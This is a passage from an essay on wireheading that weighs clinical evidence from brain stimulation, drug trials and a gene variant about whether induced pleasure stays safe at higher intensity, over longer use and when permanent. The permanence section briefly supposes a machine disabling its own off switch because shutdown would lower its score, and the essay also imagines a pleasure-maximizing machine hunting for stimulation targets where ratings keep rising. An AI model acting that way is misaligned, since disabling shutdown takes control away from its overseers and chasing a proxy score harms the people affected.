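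Both men had Parkinson's disease, and Beeker and colleagues point out that the disease and the drugs for it can cause impulsive behavior without any stimulation. They note that the great majority of patients have no such trouble. For people with severe depression, they argue, stimulation is more likely to restore autonomy than to threaten it, because depression stops people from doing what they want.

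That argument is persuasive for treatment that brings someone from misery to a normal mood, but it gives less support to going further. Several patients told de Haan and colleagues that their partners were considerably less enthusiastic about the changes than they were themselves, and some patients hadn't noticed that they had become aggressive in traffic until other people told them. A learned reward fitted to the patients' own ratings of the hypomanic days would score those days highly, and it would not reflect problems that other people, such as a wife or a bank manager, might have reported.

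### Pressing the button

Stories about electrodes producing bliss usually go back to the psychiatrist Robert Heath, who implanted electrodes in patients in New Orleans and gave some of them a button to stimulate themselves. His best-known patient, B-19, was a suicidally depressed 24-year-old whom Heath was also trying to "cure" of homosexuality. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

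A case from 1986 is more informative about intensity because the patient controlled the strength of the current. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. The pleasure was strongest with continuous stimulation at 75 percent of the device's maximum, and she often added short bursts at full strength. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints part of the report.

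At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic sore. She tampered with the device to increase its current, although high settings had given her episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back. In the last two years covered by the report she had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive. When Portenoy tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, her verbal abilities declined, and her levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose.

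Her tampering shows that she wanted more current than the device allowed, but it doesn't show that the feeling was wonderful or that it kept improving with the current. She used 75 percent for long stretches and saved the maximum for bursts, which might mean that a steady maximum felt worse, or just that she liked having something in reserve.

Berridge and Kringelbach have spent years separating wanting from liking. They measure liking in rats by facial reactions. A rat that tastes something sweet licks its lips, much as a newborn baby does, and a rat that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Berridge and a colleague stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a part of the brain where rats will work hard to get electrical current. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but they didn't lick their lips more often. If anything, they reacted to sugar as though it tasted worse.

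Liking and wanting also respond to different chemicals in different places. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimeter in the rat's nucleus accumbens, where opioid drugs at least double the signs of liking. In a nearby "coldspot", the same drugs halve those signs, though one of the drugs still makes the rat want to eat more. Wanting depends on a much larger and more widespread system. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that the liking circuits are also more fragile, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. An electrode placed without precise knowledge of the hotspots is therefore more likely to increase wanting than liking.

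If so, counting button presses is a poor way to measure pleasure. A person who presses 1,500 times wants the next press, whether the last one felt marvelous, neutral or slightly unpleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach reread Heath's reports and found that Heath described the stimulation as pleasurable in his own summary but never quoted B-19 as saying it felt good.

Berridge and Kringelbach also suggest that a person can mistake strong wanting for pleasure, and that wanting without liking can easily become anxiety or fear. The second idea could explain how the Tübingen patient went from bliss to alarm with a change of one volt. But the first makes the theory harder to test, because any report of pleasure could be reinterpreted as wanting. The Tübingen patient rated his happiness at 10, smiled, and compared the feeling to a drug high, which is decent evidence that he liked it. Berridge and Kringelbach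 leave open whether some electrodes cause real pleasure, but they judge that most of the published cases weren't very pleasant.

### The same voltage without the pleasure

A more careful test in the same brain region gave a very different result. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in three patients with severe depression. According to *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression*, they raised the voltage from 0 to 5 volts in steps of 1, almost exactly the range used in Tübingen. The test was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the assessors knew the setting. The researchers reported no liking effects, and the patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. While it was on, one patient mentioned that he had never seen Cologne's cathedral and would like to, and he went the next day.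 A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again.

These patients felt motivated to do things but felt no particular pleasure. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*, a review, adds that their clinical scores improved with the current on and worsened with it off. Pleasure can also occur without clinical improvement. The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, a co-author of the interview study, has described a young woman whose compulsions didn't improve after surgery but who suddenly felt very happy at one setting. She asked him to leave it there. He told her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

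Nobody tried giving Denys's patient more current, so we don't know whether it would have made her happier or anxious. Her case does show that happiness and recovery don't always go together, even at one fixed setting. A machine's designers would therefore need to specify which of the two it should increase.

The double-blind test is harder to interpret. The effect of accumbens stimulation may level off without producing any pleasure, the electrodes may have missed the right spot, or the Tübingen patient's expectations may have contributed to the response. Schläpfer's three patients and the one in Tübingen are too few to tell which explanation is right. But a prediction based on Schläpfer's patients would have been wrong about the Tübingen patient at both 4 and 5 volts.

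### Targets that may level off

The best evidence against a general danger at high settings comes from Schläpfer's later work. He and the surgeon Volker Coenen treat depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers central to the reward system. If turning up pleasure circuits generally led to mania, these patients would be likely to show it. But Schläpfer told Nautilus that they had never seen hypomania in these patients. When the current was too high, the worst reaction was a tingling feeling like that from too much coffee.

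Other researchers broadly confirm that the treatment is well tolerated. *From lobotomy to connectomics*, a critical review from 2026, reports mostly visual and eye-movement side effects. A randomized trial found no difference between real and sham stimulation in the first two months, but high response rates later. Interim results from a larger trial, FORESEE III, look promising.

Schläpfer's experience counts against the idea that any strong current in the reward system causes mania, but it can't establish a plateau at settings well above the ones he used. His first trial of the target had seven patients, and seeing no cases among seven is compatible with a true rate as high as 35 percent. Even zero among 30 would be compatible with nearly 10 percent. According to the review, the treatment also works at relatively low intensities, so doctors have had little reason to go much higher. Coutinho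 and colleagues cite a Parkinson's patient who became hypomanic when one contact touched fibers feeding into this same bundle.

Mayberg's treatment gives a better reason to expect a plateau. She stimulates a different region, area 25, which tends to be overactive in depression. She thinks the current removes something painful and adds nothing. One of her patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated, but they didn't. If Mayberg is right, the benefit has to level off, because once the pain is gone, more current has nothing left to remove.

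The contrast between targets also appears in *Neuromodulation Strategies in Lifelong Bipolar Disorder*, a review of people especially prone to mania. None of the seven bipolar patients with electrodes in the white matter next to Mayberg's region became hypomanic. A bipolar patient with electrodes in the ventral capsule, closer to the nucleus accumbens, had repeated hypomanic episodes that ended quickly when the current stopped.

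An optimist could therefore reasonably say that some ways of improving mood have a built-in limit, and that doctors should prefer them. But a machine programmed to maximize pleasure would score poorly in area 25, where the benefit stops at normal mood, and would move on to contacts and targets where the ratings were still climbing. Reassuring results from one target are therefore weak evidence about the target such a search would choose.

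Turning up the current doesn't always produce pleasure. Beydler and colleagues tried to induce euphoria or a smile in a woman with OCD, because some researchers think these reactions predict a good outcome. They tested all eight contacts one at a time, with four pulse lengths, raising the current by half a milliamp every minute, and then tried contacts in combination. The woman never became euphoric, and at higher currents she felt hot, clammy and sick. Even so, her OCD had improved considerably several months later. Beydler and colleagues say about two-thirds of contacts have no noticeable effect on mood.

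Pain patients provide one of the few reports of a feeling that simply improved with intensity. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes 19 people with electrodes in the septal area, near where Heath had placed his. Low intensities relieved pain, and higher ones brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Another researcher found that stimulating the same area caused flushing and nausea. Testing stopped while the 19 patients' experiences were still good, so it's unclear whether the feeling would have kept improving, leveled off or become unpleasant at higher intensities.

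### Why the record thins out at the top

Most of the evidence comes from doctors who were trying to avoid extremes. They usually choose the electrode contact that helps at the lowest voltage with tolerable side effects, and they turn the current down when a patient becomes frightened or too cheerful. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation*, a 2024 study of OCD patients, describes disinhibited, hypomanic behavior as a common side effect of "overstimulation", a term that implies the setting is a mistake to correct.

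This is good medical practice, but it leaves a lopsided record. *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that 60 percent of patients had responded at their last follow-up, on average two and a half years after treatment began, and that improvement tended to grow with time. These long-term results are good, but they measure relief from OCD, at settings that doctors chose partly because patients tolerated them. Patients usually experience the rejected settings for only minutes or hours.

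## Duration: from single sessions to years

Suppose ten thousand volunteers each spend an hour at a mild setting of the stimulator and nobody comes to harm. The most optimistic assumption about longer use is that the danger is the same in every hour, however long someone has already been stimulated. We can then add the volunteers' hours together, and ten thousand hours without an accident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3 accidents per 10,000 hours. But a year has 8,766 hours, so a person who stayed at that setting for a year could have as much as a 93 percent chance of an accident.

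That assumption is also often wrong, because later hours can differ from the first. A pleasure can fade as the brain adjusts to it, or become unpleasant. Harm can build up for days before anyone notices it.

### Pleasures that fade and reverse

The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit explained fading and reversal together in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974). In their account, a stimulus sets off an immediate reaction, the a-process, which stays about as strong as the stimulus and ends with it. The a-process sets off a second reaction, the b-process, which has the opposite emotional effect and builds up and fades slowly. The person's feeling at any moment is the a-process minus the b-process. A pleasure therefore peaks early and settles to a lower level as the b-process grows. When the stimulus stops, only the b-process is left, and the person feels worse than normal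 until it fades.

Solomon and Corbit also proposed that the b-process gets stronger and lasts longer with repetition, while the a-process stays the same. Someone's first doses of an opiate give a rush and then mild discomfort. After many doses, the rush is weak and the withdrawal is long and miserable. The theory also applies to unpleasant stimuli. Novice parachutists are terrified during the jump and dazed afterwards, but experienced ones are only tense beforehand and can feel elated for hours afterwards.

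In a simple mathematical version, the current produces a pleasure a for as long as it is on, and the opposing reaction b moves toward a ceiling of ka with a time constant of τ hours:

db/dt = (ka − b) / τ.

After t hours the person feels a − ka(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Let a be 10, and compare a case where k is 0.9 and τ is 15 with one where k is 1.2 and τ is 20. After an hour the person feels 9.42 in the first case and 9.41 in the second, and ten thousand ratings with a standard deviation of 1 wouldn't be enough to reliably tell them apart. After a week the person is still slightly happy in the first case, at +1, and unhappy in the second, at −2. Ratings from the first hour can be used mostly to estimate the ratio k/τ, which determines how fast the opposing reaction starts to grow, and they give almost no information about how large it eventually gets.

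The company could distinguish the two cases better by asking its volunteers again fifteen hours after the session, when they would feel 0.21 below normal in the first case and 0.28 below in the second. Ten thousand ratings would be enough to show the difference. The difference matters because the total pleasure in this model, over a session and its whole aftermath, is a(1 − k) for each hour of stimulation. If k is 1.2, the total is negative even for a single hour, though the volunteers would rate that hour at about 9.7 on average. But the company couldn't learn from follow-up after one session how much the b-process would strengthen with repetition.

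The theory fits addictive drugs better than everyday pleasures, since few people feel miserable for days after a good concert. It therefore gives a reason to expect that a long-lasting induced pleasure might fade or reverse, but doesn't prove that it must.

### A baseline that moves

George Koob and Michel Le Moal developed the idea further in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (2001). Homeostasis means keeping something at a fixed level, as a thermostat does, whereas allostasis means staying stable by changing the level itself, as when a person's blood pressure stays high through years of stress.

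In this account, a drug first raises a person's mood. In response, the brain's reward circuits become less sensitive and its stress systems become more active. If the person waits long enough before the next dose, both return to normal. If he takes the next dose too soon, he starts from a slightly lower mood, and the brain's new adjustment adds to what remains of the old one. After many such doses, the drug may lift him only to his original normal mood, and his baseline may stay low long after he quits.

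In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob let rats inject themselves with cocaine by pressing a lever, one group for an hour a day and the other for six. The one-hour rats took about the same amount every day, while the six-hour rats took more and more as the days went by, even in the first hour of each session. In 2002 Ahmed, Koob and colleagues also measured the smallest current that the rats would work for through an electrode in a reward area of the brain. This threshold stayed level in the one-hour rats but rose steadily in the six-hour rats, which suggests that the same current had become less rewarding to them.

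A researcher who ran only the one-hour sessions would have seen a stable habit, even with more rats. The volunteers who used the stimulator also had an hour each. But cocaine differs from electrical stimulation, and there is a lot of evidence from rats about electrical stimulation alone.

### Rats that kept pressing

James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would press a lever to receive a brief current in certain parts of the brain. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times over 12 hours. When the experimenters turned the current off, the rats soon stopped pressing.

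A rat working for food slows down as it fills up, but a rat working for electrical brain stimulation often doesn't. Olds gave rats continuous access to a lever that delivered the stimulation and reported in 1958 that some with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed it about 2,000 times an hour for a day or more, until they were exhausted. After sleeping, they started again. Rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain did slow down after some hours, so whether stimulation satiates depends partly on where the electrode is.

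The famous stories of rats starving themselves for electrical brain stimulation come from experiments that restricted when they could eat. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for current, with no other chance to eat. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the hour on the current that they starved. But Valenstein and Beer had found in 1964 that rats did much better when food, water and current were available around the clock. One rat averaged about 30 presses a minute over roughly three weeks and still ate, slept and kept up its weight.

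A rat with plenty of time can fit its meals around a powerful reward, so starvation is not inevitable, contrary to popular belief. But a rat that has to choose between food and the current may choose the current, even when its life depends on eating. A wireheaded person at setting 10 might therefore be fine if a nurse brings meals, but in serious trouble otherwise.

Optimists can also draw a good argument against tolerance from the rats. In ordinary laboratory use, the lowest current a rat will work for tends to stay stable for weeks or months, which is why Ahmed and Koob's group could use it as a measure. If every induced pleasure triggered an ever-stronger opposing reaction, this threshold should rise on its own. However, the rats may keep working more because they want the stimulation than because they like it, so a stable threshold doesn't prove that the thousandth session felt as good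 as the first.

### A drug that seemed safe for a day

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, and so raises anandamide levels. The body makes anandamide, which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. In 2015 the research company Biotrial began giving the drug to healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. After the trial ended in disaster, the French medicines agency, ANSM, asked a committee of experts to find out why. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016) gives a detailed account.

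The volunteers took these doses:

| Schedule | Doses | Volunteers on the drug | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg | 6 at each dose | None |
| Two doses, 20 days apart | 40 mg | 12 | None |
| Daily for 10 days | 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg | 6 at each dose | None |
| Daily for 5 or 6 days | 50 mg | 6 | One death, four others ill |

Biotrial had planned a final group at 100 mg a day for ten days. The two-dose group was a side study of how food affects the drug. According to ANSM (2016), its members took one dose on an empty stomach and one after a fatty breakfast.

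On the evening of the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. The other five took their sixth dose at eight the next morning, before the results of his brain scan were available. He was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began. Four of the others developed headaches, and some also had trouble with balance, memory or consciousness. Two of them still had symptoms when they left hospital. The remaining volunteer reported no symptoms. Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues describe damage to the hippocampi, which are important for memory, and to the pons, part of the brainstem, in *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*.

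The single doses had made 50 mg a day seem safe. In volunteers who took 100 mg once, the drug's half-life (the time the body needs to remove half of it) averaged about 10 hours. At that rate the body would clear about 81 percent of the drug between daily doses. Someone on 50 mg a day would never have more than about 62 mg in the body, less than the 100 mg other volunteers had taken at once without trouble.

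But the half-life didn't stay at 10 hours. ANSM's committee found that blood levels in the 50 mg group were still rising at the fifth and sixth doses, and it thought the drug had probably accumulated in the brain. If the half-life in the brain were 48 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten days at 20 mg would build up to the equivalent of about 66 mg, and five days at 50 mg to about 141 mg. If the drug became dangerous somewhere between 100 and 141 mg, that would explain why only the 50 mg group fell ill.

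There were a few hints in advance. In all four animal species that Bial tested, the highest daily dose with no observed harm was lower over three months than over four weeks. It fell from 100 to 25 mg per kilogram of body weight in mice, from 30 to 10 in rats, from 50 to 20 in dogs, and from 100 to 75 in monkeys. Two volunteers on 10 mg a day also had brief spells of blurred vision, which the trial's monitors judged irrelevant. The committee found nothing in the animal data that should have ruled out a human trial. It was more critical of the jump from 20 to 50 mg, which Biotrial based on blood measurements from the 10 mg group.

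Accidents like this are very rare. Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, cite an analysis of 11,028 healthy volunteers who took experimental drugs at Pfizer's testing sites. There were 34 serious adverse events, none of them life-threatening. So we shouldn't expect brain damage whenever someone takes a new drug for longer. But the case shows that the effects of a large single dose can be a poor guide to those of a smaller daily dose, even over a week.

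### Was it the drug or the anandamide?

High anandamide probably did not cause the volunteers' illness. In people, 5 mg of the drug already blocked almost all the FAAH, so 50 mg could hardly block more, and anandamide should have leveled off too. The volunteers who took 5, 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days had therefore experienced nearly the full intended effect without brain damage. Higher doses left more spare drug to bind to other targets in the brain, which ANSM's committee considered the most likely cause of the illness.

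Laboratory work supports that explanation. In *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues compared the drug with PF-04457845, another FAAH blocker that people had tolerated well. Among about 60 related enzymes in human cells, PF-04457845 had one major unintended target, a close relative of FAAH, while BIA 10-2474 had several, including enzymes that process fats. In human nerve cells, a high concentration of BIA 10-2474 changed the levels of 54 of the 161 fats measured. PF-04457845 caused fewer changes, mostly the expected ones. Two of the unintended targets were more sensitive in their human form than in their mouse form, so animal tests might have missed some of the danger. The researchers caution that none of this proves which target, if any, caused the injuries.

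The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar view, concluding that the toxicity was unique to BIA 10-2474, according to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose…*. Later trials have supported this so far. Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, review trials of other FAAH blockers lasting up to 12 weeks and find no reports of similar brain damage. In one study, ten days on PF-04457845 raised anandamide in the blood about tenfold. Mayo, Rabinak and colleagues (2021), in *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, describe that treatment as well tolerated, although it blocked FAAH almost completely around the clock.

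The drug used in Rennes was harmful, then, but the raised anandamide it was meant to produce apparently was not. The same distinction applies to the stimulator. A better electrode might solve the problem if the electrode is slowly damaging the tissue around it, but it won't help if the pleasure itself turns into misery after a month. An optimist can fairly say that the death in Rennes is no evidence against raised anandamide or induced pleasure.

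But producing the state requires some instrument, and evidence that the state is harmless doesn't show that the instrument is. Measuring the intended effect would not have revealed the danger in Rennes, because FAAH was almost fully blocked at both 5 mg and 50 mg. A machine that monitored only the pleasure it produced could miss a slow injury in the same way.

Raised anandamide is also a weak example of induced pleasure. The tenfold rise didn't change volunteers' ordinary mood, and Couttas and colleagues found little benefit for patients in most trials. Squirrel monkeys will work for injections of anandamide itself but not for URB597, a drug that raises it by blocking FAAH. One proposed reason is that the drug acts too slowly to be rewarding. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, noted that the effects of long-term treatment were still largely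 unknown, and 12-week trials are too short to establish them. The main human evidence on much longer periods comes from people born with raised anandamide.

### Opioids: trials of weeks, treatment for years

The gap between trial length and duration of use was much longer for opioid painkillers, and it affected millions of people. When the FDA approved OxyContin in 1995, the main trial in patients with chronic pain had lasted two weeks. Later approvals of opioids for chronic pain typically relied on trials of about 12 weeks. Doctors prescribed these drugs to many patients for years.

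Many of the 12-week trials also used a design that favored the opioid. Everyone took the drug at first, and the researchers removed people who couldn't tolerate it or got no relief. They then switched some of the remaining patients to a placebo and compared the two groups. This is an efficient way to find out whether a drug can work, but the results cover only people who did well on it at the start. Patients who suddenly switch to a placebo may also go through withdrawal, which would make the opioid look better.

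In a 2015 review, Roger Chou and colleagues found no studies that compared opioids with no opioids for chronic pain over more than a year and measured pain, daily functioning or addiction. They did find evidence that opioids increased the risk of serious harms such as overdose, especially at higher doses.

In a randomized trial published in 2018, Erin Krebs and colleagues assigned 240 US veterans with chronic back pain, or pain from arthritis of the hip or knee, to opioids or to other painkillers. After 12 months the two groups functioned about equally well in daily life. Average pain was slightly worse on opioids, at 4.0 out of 10 compared with 3.5, and the opioid group had more side effects. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, which usually inflates the apparent benefit of a drug that people believe is strong. The trial excluded people already on long-term opioids, so it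 can't show what would happen if they stopped.

On July 31, 2025, thirty years after OxyContin's approval, the FDA announced that it was requiring changes to the labels of opioid painkillers to emphasize the risks of long-term use. The new labels had to summarize study findings on addiction, misuse and overdose, warn more clearly that higher doses carry higher risks, and drop wording that doctors might take as support for indefinite treatment. The FDA still allows long-term treatment. It also told manufacturers to run a new randomized trial of the long-term benefits and risks, so it still didn't think the existing evidence was good enough.

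Opioids failed partly because of the drugs' other effects and partly because of problems with the relief itself. Overdoses kill mainly by stopping people's breathing, which has little to do with whether pain relief is good. Tolerance and withdrawal are closer to what Solomon and Corbit described, because the relief weakens and its absence becomes painful. Some patients may also become more sensitive to pain. The 12-week trials were evidence that opioids can relieve pain for 12 weeks. More trials of the same length would have made that conclusion more precise, but doctors would still have had to guess about the second year.

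### Living with an electrode

The best long-term evidence for the optimist comes from patients who have had deep brain stimulation for years. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Roet, Boonstra and colleagues, 2020) reviews one study of 11 patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. After a year, 45 percent had improved by at least half on a standard depression scale, and the improvement lasted until the final follow-up at four years. In patients with electrodes in or near Mayberg's area 25, response rates were 62.5 percent after one year, 46 percent after two and 75 percent after three. Most patients in another study of that region were still benefiting after up to eight years.

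These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain always cancels out a long-lasting stimulus. However, the patients and their doctors knew that the current was on, and there was no untreated comparison group over those years. Shorter comparisons of real and sham stimulation had mixed results. In one large trial of Mayberg's target, 20 percent of patients responded to six months of real stimulation and 17 percent to sham. A trial of another target, with 30 patients over 16 weeks, also found no significant difference.

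A Dutch trial led by Isidoor Bergfeld is more informative about duration. Doctors first spent up to a year adjusting the current in 25 patients with severe depression. They then gave 16 of them a few weeks of real stimulation and a few weeks of sham, without telling them which was which. The average depression score, where higher is worse, was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off, so the current was still helping after many months of use. The average for all 25 patients before treatment had been 22.2, so turning off the current seems to have returned people roughly to where they started. A strong opponent process would have left them much worse off, at least for a while. The comparison is rough because the 16 weren't the whole group, but it does favor the optimist's view.

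Early results can also underestimate a treatment's benefit. In the first trial of Mayberg's target, two of six patients had responded after one month and four after six months. Some researchers think the large sham-controlled trial failed partly because six months was too short for its patients, whose current episodes of depression had lasted 12 years on average. A machine that evaluated this treatment by its effects in the first hour might wrongly reject it.

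As in the OCD follow-ups, doctors chose these settings to treat patients, not to produce intense pleasure. The average patient in Bergfeld's trial was still mildly to moderately depressed with the current on. The closest record of strong pleasure over years is the case of Portenoy's patient, who controlled her own current and ended up anxious and inactive.

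## Permanence: states that no trial can sample or undo

The depression patients who kept their electrodes for up to eight years could have asked a doctor to switch off the current at any time. A state is permanent if the person in it has no such way out. If a machine irreversibly rewires a woman's brain, she is in a permanent state from the first minute, even if she dies a week later.

A state can become permanent in several ways. A procedure may destroy tissue that nobody can restore, or a machine may disable its off switch because shutdown would lower its score. The state may also remove the wish to leave, so that a man stays in it for years with a working off button in his hand, and inspecting the device would not reveal the problem.

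Some losses are only partly irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. Another forest may later grow there and look much like the old one, but with a different ecology. A brain might likewise recover only partly from rewiring.

Every finished trial, however long, put people in a temporary state, and the fact that it was temporary may have affected the results. A volunteer who knows she'll be home for dinner may enjoy a state that would frighten her if she thought it would never end. Researchers could avoid this problem only by putting some people into the state permanently and observing them. Others could learn from the results, but the first subjects couldn't withdraw, and after twenty years the study would still have no data on what happens later. Nobody has run such a study on induced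 pleasure, but a rare genetic condition comes close to one.

### A woman born with raised anandamide

A 66-year-old woman had a thumb operation at a hospital in Scotland. The operation normally hurts a good deal afterwards, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol, and her doctors referred her to specialists in the genetics of pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she had inherited a common variant that weakens FAAH, the enzyme that breaks down anandamide, and a much rarer deletion in a neighboring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 2.0 picomoles of anandamide per milliliter, about 70 percent more than the average of 1.2 in four other people.

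She was happy, talkative and optimistic. At 70 she scored zero, the minimum, on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a brief "pleasant glow" in the mouth.

The condition also had drawbacks. She had long-standing memory lapses and often forgot a word mid-sentence or where she had put her keys. She had burned herself many times and often noticed only when she smelled her burning flesh. One of her hips had worn out so badly that surgeons replaced it when she was 65, but it had never hurt.

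An optimist would consider her case better evidence about permanence than any drug trial. She has never been able to turn off her good mood, and there is no sign that it wore off or turned into its opposite, although a slow opponent process would have had nearly seventy years to cancel it. The harms came mostly from missing pain signals, and a person who knew about the problem could take precautions against burns.

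But she is only one person. If a disaster were equally likely in every year of such a life, 66 years without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 4.5 percent a year. Even that overstates the evidence, because doctors found her through thumb surgery at 66, and someone with the same genes who died at 20 because her appendicitis didn't hurt would not have lived to be found that way. Habib and colleagues think that other people probably have the condition without knowing it, and nobody knows how their lives have gone.

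It's also unclear how much pleasure her genes have given her. The questionnaires measure anxiety and depression, and plenty of people without the deletion also score zero on them. Her blood had roughly triple the normal level of two substances related to anandamide, and the researchers don't know whether anandamide or one of these two accounts for the lack of pain. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, feels somewhat less pain than most people.

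The biggest limit is intensity. Her level has been about 1.7 times normal for a lifetime, while volunteers who took the FAAH blocker PF-04457845 had roughly ten times the normal level for ten days. Neither is close to ten times normal for a lifetime. An optimist could combine the two results only by assuming that a level that is safe for days stays safe for decades, and a similar assumption failed in the trial of BIA 10-2474. Her case therefore supports permanence at about her own level, but provides little evidence about a permanent version of anything stronger.

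Her brain also developed in this state, so she had no earlier personality to lose. An adult who had the same change at 40 would have one. Such a change may eventually become possible. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, copied her deletion into human kidney cells and found it roughly halved the activity of the FAAH gene. They hope this work will lead to new drugs and gene therapies. A patient can stop taking a pill, but might not be able to undo a change to her DNA.

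### Approval from inside the state

Suppose the company did put a hundred people at setting 10 permanently, and a year later all of them said they were glad and would never go back. We would naturally count this as strong evidence in favor of the state.

Kaj Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, gives a counterexample he calls "anti-wireheading". Someone rewires a man so that he is in excruciating pain, seeks to stay that way, and compulsively tries to get the pain back if it stops. The man would vote to continue every time, but hardly anyone would conclude that the rewiring had been good for him. Because wanting and liking are separate, a technician could combine the wish to continue with any feeling, or even make people enjoy every minute and want it to stop.

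This is a good argument against relying on the wish to continue, but a weaker one against relying on reports of how the state feels. The anti-wirehead would say he wanted to go on, but if we asked whether it hurt, an honest answer would be that it was agony. So the hundred people's statement that they would never go back is poor evidence. Their statement that it feels wonderful is better evidence, provided the stimulation hasn't also changed how they describe their feelings.

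Wei Dai replied to Sotala that people who have never felt the state shouldn't be so sure they don't want it. He compared it to choosing between two unfamiliar flavors of ice cream. You pick the red one because you like red, but you should switch if a reliable adviser tells you that you would choose the blue one once you knew how both tasted. In Dai's view, learning how something feels is an ordinary way to correct a preference, unlike having your brain altered until you prefer it. He thought someone who learned how anti-wireheading felt, without the rewiring that makes people seek it, would obviously refuse it.

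Sotala agreed that he would switch to the blue ice cream, but said this was because he already wanted the better taste. A person who wants the best life she can have without wireheading won't change her mind on hearing that wireheading feels even better than she thought. He also doubted that anyone can pass on the feeling itself, since remembering great happiness doesn't make a person as happy as she was at the time.

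Dai's distinction suggests that a fair test is whether a person would choose the state if she knew how it felt but was otherwise unchanged by it. Researchers can approximate this test for a temporary state. A volunteer spends a day at setting 3, the effects wear off, and a month later she decides whether to go back. The test is imperfect because she may still crave the stimulation after it stops, but it is much better than asking her while the current is on, which is when the Tübingen patient asked for a higher voltage. No one can take the test for a permanent state, because the effects never wear off.

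### Discovering a preference or acquiring one

A larger study wouldn't solve this. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy imagine an experiment in which a vampire bites a randomly chosen half of a group of students. Beforehand, few of the students want to be vampires. Afterwards, all the bitten students say that their lives are richer and that they have no desire to go back, while the others haven't changed their minds. The bite clearly caused the approval, but the data fit equally well with the students having discovered something they had always wanted without realizing it and with the bite having replaced their preferences with a vampire's.

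Paul and Healy's more realistic example is an economics course that makes students more selfish. The course may have shown the students how to get what they wanted all along, or it may have indoctrinated them. Researchers could measure selfishness beforehand and randomize separately among selfish and unselfish students. That would give a more precise estimate of how much the course changes each group, but wouldn't show which explanation was right. Paul and Healy think the students' own accounts are useful as a warning that a deep change may have happened, but can't settle what kind it was.

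In the same way, if ten thousand permanent residents of setting 10 all approved of it, both explanations would still be possible. A hedonist may not care which is right, because vampires who really feel marvelous are well off by her standard, whatever they used to want. The uncertainty matters to someone who thinks her present attachments should count in the decision.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) asks when people should let a predicted preference guide them. In her example of this common reasoning, a writer stays home to work on a paper instead of going to a movie because she knows she'll be glad tomorrow. But suppose a drug would lead someone to make terrible choices while keeping them delighted with those choices. The fact that they would be glad they took it is no reason to take it. Harman therefore limits her question to cases where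 the later preference would be reasonable and wouldn't come from misleading evidence.

Even reasonable gladness may not help with the choice. Harman gives the example of a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby. She would love the child and be glad to have had it, but if she waited, she would probably be glad of that too. If she should do whatever she would later be glad of, then she should both have the baby now and wait, so the reasoning must fail somewhere. Similarly, the residents of setting 10 may be glad they went in, while people who refused are glad they stayed out.

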